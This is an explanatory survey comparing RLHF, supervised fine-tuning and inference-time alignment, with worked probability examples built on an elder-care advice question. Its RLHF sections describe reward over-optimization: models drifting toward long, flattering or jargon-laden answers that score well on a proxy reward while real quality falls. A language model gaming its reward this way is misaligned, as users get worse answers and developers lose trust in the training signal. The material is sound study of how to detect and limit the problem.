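# RLHF, supervised fine-tuning and inference-time alignment: how three ways of giving language models values compare

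## What value alignment means and how the three families are compared

Value alignment is the effort to make an AI system act on values that people have chosen for it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, need it because pre-training only teaches them to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, which does not automatically make them good assistants. For example, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes giving a model that has only been pre-trained an article on daylight saving time and an instruction to summarise it in three sentences. The model will probably continue the article instead. It may also reproduce prejudice from its training text.

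Developers correct this in three ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to score highly on a second model that imitates human judgements. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to reproduce example answers. Inference-time alignment steers the answers while the model runs, in the simplest case with a written prompt, without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). According to Xiao and Zhu, developers typically apply all three to the same model, starting with fine-tuning, then RLHF, then prompting. It is therefore usually hard to tell from a finished chatbot what any one method contributed. The methods differ in how easily people can tell which values went in and what the model learned from them, and in how many different sets of values each can serve.

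### A model as a set of probabilities

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. It builds that probability token by token, a token being a word or a fragment of one:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The symbol π stands for the policy, which is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. In these terms, all three families make some responses more likely and others less likely.

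Suppose a user writes that their elderly mother can no longer live safely alone but refuses to move into a care home, and asks what to do. A real model spreads its probability over a vast number of responses, but this example groups them into three kinds. Response A advises respecting the mother's refusal, response B advises arranging the move anyway, and response C sets out the case for each and leaves the decision to the family. In this example, the model gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% before alignment. The model before a given alignment step is called the reference model. After alignment, the tuned model gives them 10%, 30% and 60%.

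The usual measure of how far the model has moved is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For each response it takes the logarithm of the new probability over the old one, and it averages these using the new probabilities as weights:

KL(new ‖ old) = 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 0.50

Zero would mean no change. The measure is not symmetric, so swapping old and new gives a different value, 0.58. The direction matters because RLHF and SFT use different weights. RLHF penalises the tuned model for differing from the reference model, weighted by the tuned model's own probabilities, while SFT weights by the example answers and moves the model towards them.

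Nearly every method also involves preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Someone who sees B and C and picks C has produced one. The pair does not record why they chose C, which could be because of the respect it showed to the mother, its tone, or just its greater length.

### What a model can be aligned with

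"Values" can mean several different things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates six possible targets for alignment: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, objective interests, and moral values. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) sorts the targets that language-model researchers have used into instructions, preferences and values, and divides values into written principles and more basic theories. Four targets are enough for comparing methods.

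Instructions, such as the request for a three-sentence summary, are the simplest thing to align with, but a model can take them too literally. Gabriel gives the example of an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race. Aligning with what the person meant would fix that case, though people can also mean something misinformed or harmful.

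Preferences are what people show by choosing. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how 40 contractors were hired to write example answers and rank the outputs of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model. The researchers said they had aligned the model with the stated preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", and they did not claim to have aligned it with human values in general. Gabriel has deeper objections to preferences as a target, because people prefer things that harm them, have preferences about how others should live, and learn to want little when they have had little.

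A principle is a standard stated in words. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, one of which is to remove anything harmful, unethical, racist or illegal. For the care-home question, a principle might be "respect the choices of competent adults".

Intrinsic values underlie principles of this kind. Yao and colleagues treat them as the most advanced target, a general account of what is good and bad that should hold steady across situations. Their main example is the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, grouped under openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence. They also call training "intrinsic" when the model works from the principle itself and not only from behaviour that happens to fit it. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes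 a tighter definition of values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely means to something else. Researchers can apply this definition by asking people about a choice and the criteria behind it.

In practice the second target dominates, and most experiments that claim to measure "value alignment" are experiments on preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 much-cited papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. It reports that 79% never define or describe values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% name no particular group whose values the model should follow. The exact percentages call for some caution. The team gathered papers that cite at least one of four starting papers, all closely tied to learning from human preferences, which probably inflates the share that rely on preferences. The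 annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values, which is weak agreement after correcting for chance. Even so, these problems can't account for the gap between 82% for preferences and 9% for principles.

Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis", his name for the view that engineers can solve the technical problem first and add whatever values they like later. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, so it suits moral theories that do the same, such as utilitarianism. Rights are harder to fit into this approach, because a right is meant to hold even when breaking it would raise the total. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) is more permissive, arguing that a reward function can in principle express any desired behaviour, although it may be an awkward way to write down norms or agreements between people. The two positions are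 fairly close. The choice of values and the choice of method are separate, but some combinations take much more work than others.

### The three families and the claims made about them

The three-way division used here comes from a survey that Wang, Duan and colleagues, in *On the Essence and Prospect*, presented at the IJCAI conference in 2024. They start from an informal definition of alignment by the researcher Paul Christiano, "A is trying to do what H wants it to do", and turn it into mathematics. Let H be a person and A an AI system, each with a utility function U that gives every action a number. Then A is aligned with H if, whenever H ranks one action above another, A ranks them the same way:

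U_H(y₁) > U_H(y₂) implies U_A(y₁) > U_A(y₂)

They measure misalignment by comparing gaps in utility, averaged over pairs of actions:

L = average of | [U_H(y₁) − U_H(y₂)] − [U_A(y₁) − U_A(y₂)] |

These two formulas do not quite match. Suppose the user's utilities for responses A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, and the model's are 0, 2 and 4. The order is the same, so the model counts as aligned under the definition, but L is about 1.3. Because the definition depends only on order, it does not distinguish a slightly worse answer from a disastrous one. L takes size into account, but it requires both parties' utilities to be on a common scale, which nobody has. Both formulas also contain a single H. If the mother and her children rank the three responses differently, we have to apply the definition to each of them separately, and it gives no rule for combining the results.

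Wang and colleagues describe two routes to a small L. Value learning fits a reward function to human judgements and uses it to train the model. Imitation learning uses no reward function and brings the model's distribution as close as possible to that of good behaviour. RLHF belongs mainly to value learning, although the penalty that ties the tuned model to its reference model is a kind of imitation. SFT is imitation learning, and they count prompting as imitation too, because examples in the prompt let a frozen model infer what they have in common, such as a value, and respond accordingly. They also classify direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, as SFT, though this is open to dispute.

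The definition of the third family has changed. Wang and colleagues called it "in-context alignment" in a longer version of their paper posted in March 2024. That name suggests prompts and examples, but the section already included methods in which a model checks and rewrites its own output. The conference version renames the family "inference-time alignment" and makes post-processing an explicit branch, which can include a separate model that corrects the first model's output. Xiao and Zhu also include rescoring, in which a scoring system rates several finished outputs and picks among them. The broader definition, which covers any method that changes the answers without changing the model's weights, is more useful.

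Their verdicts on the three families are these:

| Family | In its favour | Against it | On interpretability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF | Generalises relatively well | Unstable and costly; at least three models in memory | Unresolved |
| SFT | Stable and fast; one or two models in memory | Weaker generalisation; depends heavily on data quality | Worse than RLHF, because training learns no explicit reward |
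| Inference-time | Little or no training; original abilities stay intact | Depends on the model's ability to understand and follow instructions | No verdict |

All of these judgements need testing, especially those on interpretability. Wang and colleagues support the RLHF verdict with a citation and the SFT verdict with a one-line reason, and they ran no experiment of their own for either. The SFT reason assumes that people can understand a learned reward. A reward model does give response C a score, say 2.7, but the score doesn't explain why C earned it. The complaint about inference-time methods fits prompting well but rescoring badly, because a model doesn't have to understand the ranking when its outputs are ranked externally. The judgements also date from 2024, and models have become far better at following instructions since then.

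### Four questions about interpretability

Wang and colleagues describe the interpretability of alignment as understanding both the alignment process and the AI's value-based decisions. That is too much for one word to carry, because a method can do well on one part and badly on another. It helps to ask four things separately:

1. Can people read the target? Anyone can read a written principle. Tens of thousands of preference pairs are legible one at a time and opaque as a whole.
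2. Can people read what the model learned? A model trained on "respect the choices of competent adults" may have learned that, or it may have learned to agree with whoever is typing.
3. Can researchers locate the change inside the model, in particular weights or patterns of activity?
4. Can anyone predict how the model will behave on cases unlike those in training?

The judgment that SFT is harder to interpret applies only to the second question. SFT may well do better on the first, because its target is a set of answers that a person can read.

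The second question is also the one where judging a model by its outputs can mislead. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares language models on organisational decisions, scoring both their answers and how they reach them. In one domain, models with very different process scores reached similar accuracy. Two models could both recommend the care home, one because it is safer for the mother and the other because it is more convenient for her children, and nobody would see the difference until a case came up where safety and convenience favoured different choices.

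### Three kinds of pluralism

The other measure is how many different value targets a method can serve. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a single model can be pluralistic, and the care-home question shows how they differ.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", political scientists' term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Response C qualifies if A and B are the only reasonable positions. Someone has to decide what counts as reasonable, and a poor choice produces false balance.

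A steerably pluralistic model faithfully takes on a particular perspective when asked. It answers A when told to put personal independence first and B when told to put physical safety first. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation for a single user as a case of this. One risk is stereotyping, where the model gives an oversimplified version of a group's outlook. Someone must also decide which perspectives are off limits.

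A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 50% of a country's adults favour A, 30% favour B and 20% want both sides set out, the model should answer in those proportions. This suits simulated opinion surveys. It is a poor fit for advice, because each user gets only one answer drawn from the distribution, and the model repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

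One model may not be able to satisfy all three definitions. A model that always gives C is Overton-pluralistic, but its answers don't match the distribution of views in that country. The kinds of pluralism are also not each tied to one family of methods. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) divides earlier work into methods that build differing preferences into the weights and methods that steer outputs as the model runs. It then uses RLHF to teach a single small model to present several perspectives.

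Pluralism is different from variety in a model's outputs, which researchers often measure by entropy, a number that rises as probability spreads more evenly. A model that gives A, B and C with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% has the same entropy as the population above, 1.03, but swaps the shares of the largest and smallest groups. The model that always gives C has an entropy of zero, yet it shows every user both positions. Entropy also doesn't measure steerability, which depends on how the answers change when the request does.

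The two quantities are easily confused because they can move together. Sorensen and colleagues compared human answers to multiple-choice surveys with those of models before and after alignment. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that is zero when two distributions are identical. On questions about global issues, the distance between the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and American respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53 after alignment, and the distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.40 to 0.55. The distance also rose for nearly every other model, and entropy fell. The exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, where the team could not establish which training the two versions had received. The result concerns only distributional pluralism, and because the aligned models had received different mixtures of fine-tuning and RLHF,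 we cannot tell from it which of the two was responsible.

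## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: a learned reward and a tuned model

RLHF trains a model by having it write responses, scoring them, and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summaries, and in 2022 OpenAI extended it to nearly any kind of instruction with InstructGPT. Training requires far more scores than people could provide as it runs, so a reward model trained on human ratings scores the responses.

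### The three steps

Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which produces a model that can at least attempt the task. This model is both the starting point for reinforcement learning and the reference model.

In the second step, people compare responses and developers fit the reward model to their choices. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, r(x, y), in place of token probabilities. To connect these numbers to choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

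P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Suppose the three responses to the care-home question have rewards of 0 for A (respect the refusal), 1 for B (arrange the move) and 2 for C (set out both sides). Then a rater should pick C over B 73% of the time and C over A 88% of the time. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice:

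loss = −ln P(preferred response beats rejected response)

If the rater picks C over B, the loss is 0.31. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together. Only the differences between rewards matter, so rewards of 100, 101 and 102 would fit equally well. C's reward of 2 therefore ranks it above B without showing that C is good. The loss also covers only the pairs that people compared. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) compares the reward to an incomplete contract, which settles the cases its drafters thought of and leaves the rest open.

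The third step tunes the model to maximise its average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

J(π) = average of r(x, y) under π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

### The distribution that RLHF aims for

This objective has an exact solution. Writing out both terms for one prompt gives

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

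J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)])

The term in square brackets is nearly a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting π* gives J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so π* is the best policy. The ideal outcome of RLHF is therefore the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

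For the care-home question with β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by these gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, which add up to 2.793. Dividing each result by that sum gives the third row below.

| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | | |
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.70 | 0 |
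| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.76 | 0.92 |

As a check, J at β = 1 is 1.03 for the optimum, 0.70 for the unchanged reference model, and 0.39 for a model that always answers C. Always answering C scores lower than the reference model because the penalty for moving that far from it exceeds the extra reward. The formula also implies that RLHF can only reweight responses that the reference model might already give. If π_ref(y) is zero, the tuned model's probability of y is also zero, whatever the reward.

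### What β buys and costs

Lowering β raises the average reward, but each further gain adds more KL divergence. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 adds 0.41 to the average reward but nearly triples the KL divergence. It also removes most of the remaining probability of the less favoured answers, with A falling from 18% to under 4%. The value β = 1 has a natural meaning because the Bradley-Terry model fixes the scale of the rewards. Raters prefer C to B at odds of 2.72 to 1, and the optimum at β = 1 multiplies the model's original odds between C and B by exactly that factor. At any lower β, the model's odds shift by more than the raters' odds.

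That matters most when the reward is wrong. Suppose there is also a response D, a long, flattering letter that never answers the question. The reference model writes it once in a thousand times, so raters have rarely seen such a letter, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a 5. The optimum gives D about 5% of the probability at β = 1 and 62% at β = 0.5. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a similar case, in which the least acceptable of three responses has a reference probability of 2% and the highest reward. Reward and acceptability still rise together across the reference model's typical output, so a developer who tested the reward model on ordinary responses would find nothing wrong.

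A high β protects against such errors, but it also preserves whatever was wrong with the reference model.

### How PPO and GRPO approach the optimum

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Training instead samples some responses, scores them, and adjusts the weights a little at a time. The standard algorithm for years was proximal policy optimization (PPO). For each token, PPO estimates an advantage, which measures how much better things went than expected. The expectation comes from a value model, a further network that learns alongside the policy. PPO then maximises

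min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. The clip stops any single update from going too far. With ε = 0.2, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% earns nothing extra. The KL penalty comes off the reward at each token.

The value model is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to guess at every token a score that usually arrives only at the end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without it. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the group:

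advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers the care-home question four times, with A, A, B and C. The rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 2, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.83. The advantages are −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51, so training makes A less likely and raises the probability of C the most. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but puts the KL penalty directly into the loss. The DeepSeek team drew 64 responses per question, with β at 0.04, and accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often needs many more samples per prompt than PPO, because each advantage is only a comparison with the other samples.

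Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, rewards of 0, 10 and 20 would produce the same advantages as 0, 1 and 2, although π* would give C nearly all the probability with the larger rewards. This amounts to using a different β for every prompt, so GRPO's optimum isn't quite π*. If every response in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

### InstructGPT, the template

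Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with all three steps, using PPO for the last. They had about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each reward-model prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. When the team shuffled these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, so the team processed all the pairs from a prompt together.

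Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons with a baseline trained only with supervised fine-tuning, the best indication here of what reinforcement learning added. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but did no better on two tests of social bias.

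RLHF also lowered scores on some academic tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The team called this drop an "alignment tax". They reversed much of it by mixing in some ordinary next-token training on the pre-training text, and labelers liked the results just as well.

### Replacing the raters

Human labels are slow to collect and hard to revise when the target changes. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced all the human labels for harmlessness with a model's judgements, guided by 16 written principles. In the first, supervised stage, a model trained only for helpfulness responded to prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, then revised each response four times, using a randomly drawn principle each time. The researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revised responses. In the second stage, this fine-tuned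 model wrote two responses to each prompt, and another model chose between them according to a principle. The researchers combined the resulting 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, then followed the ordinary RLHF procedure.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human feedback, and it almost never evaded questions. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because evaluators were told to prefer engaged answers over evasive ones, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. The principles still influence the policy only through a preference model that outputs a single number.

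Rubrics keep the written standard in the reward itself. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight, and a judge model marks each criterion as met or not:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

A rubric for the care-home question might give a weight of 1 to acknowledging the mother's right to refuse, 1 to addressing the danger of living alone, and 0.3 to suggesting a next step. A response that meets the first two criteria but not the third scores 2/2.3, or 0.87, and anyone can see which criterion it missed.

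In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using rubrics that stronger models wrote from reference answers. They tested it on a held-out part of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded with rubrics written by physicians. Training on a judge's plain 1-to-10 rating reached 23.9%. Letting the judge see a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, about two thirds of the total improvement, and adding rubrics raised it to 35.9%. Human-written rubrics did about as well as the model-written ones, at 34.8%, while a single generic rubric for every prompt did poorly in the main experiments. The best variant was also somewhat less transparent, because the judge read the criteria and then gave one overall mark.

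*Alignment and Safety in Large Language Models* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes InstructGPT's three stages as the industry standard, but by then laboratories had changed their components. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes GRPO with a KL penalty and no value model. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) divides current practice into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning against a learned judge, and reinforcement learning against a program that can check the answer, such as a unit test. For tasks that no program can check, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls rubric-based training a standard method. Both rubric papers come largely from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, so "standard" may overstate how established the method is. Developers also combine rubrics with checkable rewards, and *From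 Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which the combination beat either alone. In much of this training, human feedback now enters only through the principles, rubrics or reference answers that people write.

### Noisy labels

InstructGPT's labelers, whom OpenAI had screened and trained, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The reward model predicted the choices of labelers in its training group with 72.4% accuracy and those of other labelers with 69.6%. It therefore predicted a labeler's choices about as well as another labeler would. Some of the disagreement among labelers reflects real differences in values, but the loss treats all of it as noise.

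More data helps when the noise in the labels is random. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them. The best achievable reward still grew with the amount of data along the same kind of curve, though the fit was slightly looser. This result is reassuring about careless raters, but not about errors that raters share. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models tend to pick up on length, formatting and annotators' biases. If raters prefer long answers, collecting more labels from them will only reinforce that preference in the model.

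Another remedy is to make the labels less certain. Bai and colleagues got much better results when they trained on the judging model's probabilities than when they rounded them to 0 or 1. When the judge reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1 anyway, and the trained assistant's responses became more extreme. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked best. This may be because, under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.41 matches a target of 60%, but no finite gap matches a target of 100%, so training keeps widening the gap.

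### Over-optimization

The best-documented failure is over-optimization, in which the measured reward keeps rising while real quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, tuned a language model against each proxy, and watched both scores. The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, it followed

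gold score = d (a − b ln d)

which peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The constant a hardly changed with the size of the proxy and b changed smoothly, so the team could predict the peak. Larger proxies and more data both raised the gold score, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance.

They found that the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same whatever the value of β. The penalty only made training settle earlier on the same curve, and stopping early would have had the same effect. They warn that this may depend on their training settings, but it suggests that β limits the damage from a bad reward without correcting it.

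The problem persists with newer models and rubric rewards. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, using a weaker judge to supply the reward. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another company graded the model on separate test questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score on the same answers rose to 72%. The decline was much steeper on science questions, at more than 21 points. The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a fixed bias would shift all its scores equally and could not cause the decline.

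Their remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion counts toward the reward every time. The table shows the stronger judge's scores with and without dropout.

| Test and training | Peak score | Average, steps 400–600 | Training reward, same steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 98.0% |
| Medical, about half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 97.6% |
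| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% | 94.8% |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% | 95.7% |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given 67.5%, well above the score dropout preserved later. But finding the peak requires the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much per token. The training reward can't be used to find it, since it stays above 94% in all four runs.

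Answer quality can fall during training without rising first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a GRPO run on legal questions in which accuracy on 84 test examples fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while the proxy reward improved. On a larger set of 320 questions, the model at the end of the run got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had also become 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007, which would have given a developer little warning of the decline. If that figure is an average per token, as is usual in GRPO, whole responses had changed more than it suggests.

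An imperfect reward can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy reward that is wrong by the same amount for every response, so it still ranks them perfectly. The damage depends on whether the errors favour responses that training can reach. Lambert's lecture slides list the typical responses of this kind as long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that happen to score well. Training also changes which errors matter. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that as the policy's responses shift, the reward model has to extrapolate to text unlike its training data.

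The obvious answer is to collect new comparisons on the new responses and retrain the reward model. *DeepSeekMath* tried this, mixing in 10% of the old data each time. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining does slow over-optimization, but each round gains less than the one before. Aouad and colleagues offer a reason to expect diminishing returns from data in general. They prove that the true reward can't rise above the reference model's by more than

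σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. More optimization is useless without more data, and data enters only through the square root of a logarithm. Developers should therefore let K grow roughly in line with the logarithm of M. The experiments support the predicted effect of data, but they reweighted or selected sampled responses and did not train a policy, so the rule still needs testing in full RLHF.

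### Unstable training and cost

PPO uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. GRPO removes the value model, and computing the reward with a program removes the need for a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, so they used a 6-billion-parameter one throughout, which also saved a lot of computation.

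GRPO can be unstable too, commonly through entropy collapse, in which the policy settles on a few responses and stops exploring. Verma describes several fixes. DAPO loosens the upper clipping limit and changes how training samples prompts. Its developers reported that a model trained this way beat DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition in half the training steps, while plain GRPO scored far lower and collapsed. Dr. GRPO removes a bias that makes responses grow longer. GSPO compares the probabilities of whole responses instead of single tokens, which prevents a collapse common in models that route each token to a few specialised sub-networks. The evidence for these fixes comes mainly from mathematics and similar tasks with checkable answers, so it is less informative about training on values, where the reward itself is in doubt.

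## Supervised fine-tuning: copying good answers and learning from comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model directly on example answers, so it avoids the reward model and repeated sampling that make RLHF computationally demanding and unstable. Since 2023, developers have applied similar training to preference pairs, most often with direct preference optimization (DPO), which in theory produces the same model as RLHF.

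### Matching the distribution of the examples

The SFT loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each example response, averaged over the examples:

L_SFT(π) = −average of ln π(y | x)

For a single prompt, let p(y) be the share of demonstrators who wrote response y. The loss then splits into two parts:

L_SFT(π) = −Σ p(y) ln π(y) = KL(p ‖ π) + H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the demonstrators' answers, and training can't change it. The loss is therefore lowest when the KL divergence is zero, which means the model gives each response exactly as often as the demonstrators did.

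Suppose demonstrators answer the care-home question with A (respect the refusal) 10% of the time, B (arrange the move) 30% and C (set out both sides) 60%. The reference model, which gives these answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, has a loss of 1.40, made up of 0.90 entropy and 0.50 KL divergence. Ideal training removes the 0.50, and the model then gives each answer as often as the demonstrators do. SFT does not use rewards. If A, B and C had rewards of 2, 1 and 0, RLHF with β = 1 would give A 78% of the probability, while SFT on the same demonstrations would give it 10%.

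The loss is infinite for a model that gives zero probability to anything in the examples, so a model that always answered C would have infinite loss here, whereas under the RLHF objective it only scored badly. SFT therefore spreads probability over everything the demonstrators wrote, including what only a few of them wrote. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains why that can be undesirable. A model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but it shouldn't assert it half the time.

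Li and Liu (2026) show in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that ideal SFT gives the same model as RLHF would with a reward of β ln(p/π_ref). In the example with β = 1, the rewards are −1.61 for A, 0 for B and 1.10 for C. The equivalence fails for responses with zero reference probability, because RLHF can't make them more likely. Demonstrations, however, can teach a model something it would practically never have written.

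### Where the examples come from

SFT uses the same loss whoever wrote the answers, so what it teaches depends mostly on where the examples come from. The oldest source is people. OpenAI's labelers wrote the demonstrations for InstructGPT, and Wang and colleagues list Dolly and OpenAssistant as public collections of human-written examples. They consider this kind of data high in quality but say it takes a lot of labour to produce.

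Models can write most of the data instead. Self-Instruct starts from a small set of human-written instructions and has a language model extend it. The Baize project had ChatGPT hold conversations with itself and trained a model on the transcripts. Training on a stronger model's answers also copies the results of that model's alignment. If an RLHF-tuned model gives answers A, B and C 18%, 29% and 53% of the time, ideal SFT on its answers reproduces those shares without the developer using a reward signal.

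Prompts matter too, because the examples cover only the questions in the prompt set. In *ALMA* (2024), researchers gave a pre-trained model three to five prompts at a time, drawn from 5,000 seeds, and had it write new ones until they had 100 million. They grouped these into a million clusters and took at most one prompt per cluster in each training round, because uniform sampling would have given too much weight to common requests.

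A third source is the model's own answers, written or revised under stated principles. The first stage of Constitutional AI works this way, and Self-Align adds human-written value principles to the Self-Instruct procedure. A fourth source is selection, as in ReST, described by Wang and colleagues. The current model writes several responses to each prompt, a filter keeps the good ones, and the model trains on those. Filtering introduces a reward through the choice of examples.

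For this reason, Li and Liu argue that comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning mean little unless they specify where the demonstrations came from. InstructGPT, for example, beat its SFT baseline, but only InstructGPT had also learned from human comparisons, so the margin combines the effect of the algorithm with the effect of extra information. A fairer baseline would be a model fine-tuned on the samples that the reward model picked.

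### LIMA and the claim that alignment is superficial

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tested SFT with a small dataset by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on exactly 1,000 examples. They selected 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for creative writing, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing collection of tasks. Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models of the time. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

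From this the team proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that models learn almost all their knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and alignment only teaches them "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Their smaller experiments also supported this. Giving a 7-billion-parameter model up to 16 times as much Stack Exchange data did not improve its ratings, but filtering the data for quality raised them by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding 30 example dialogues to LIMA's training set cut failures in live conversation from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46.

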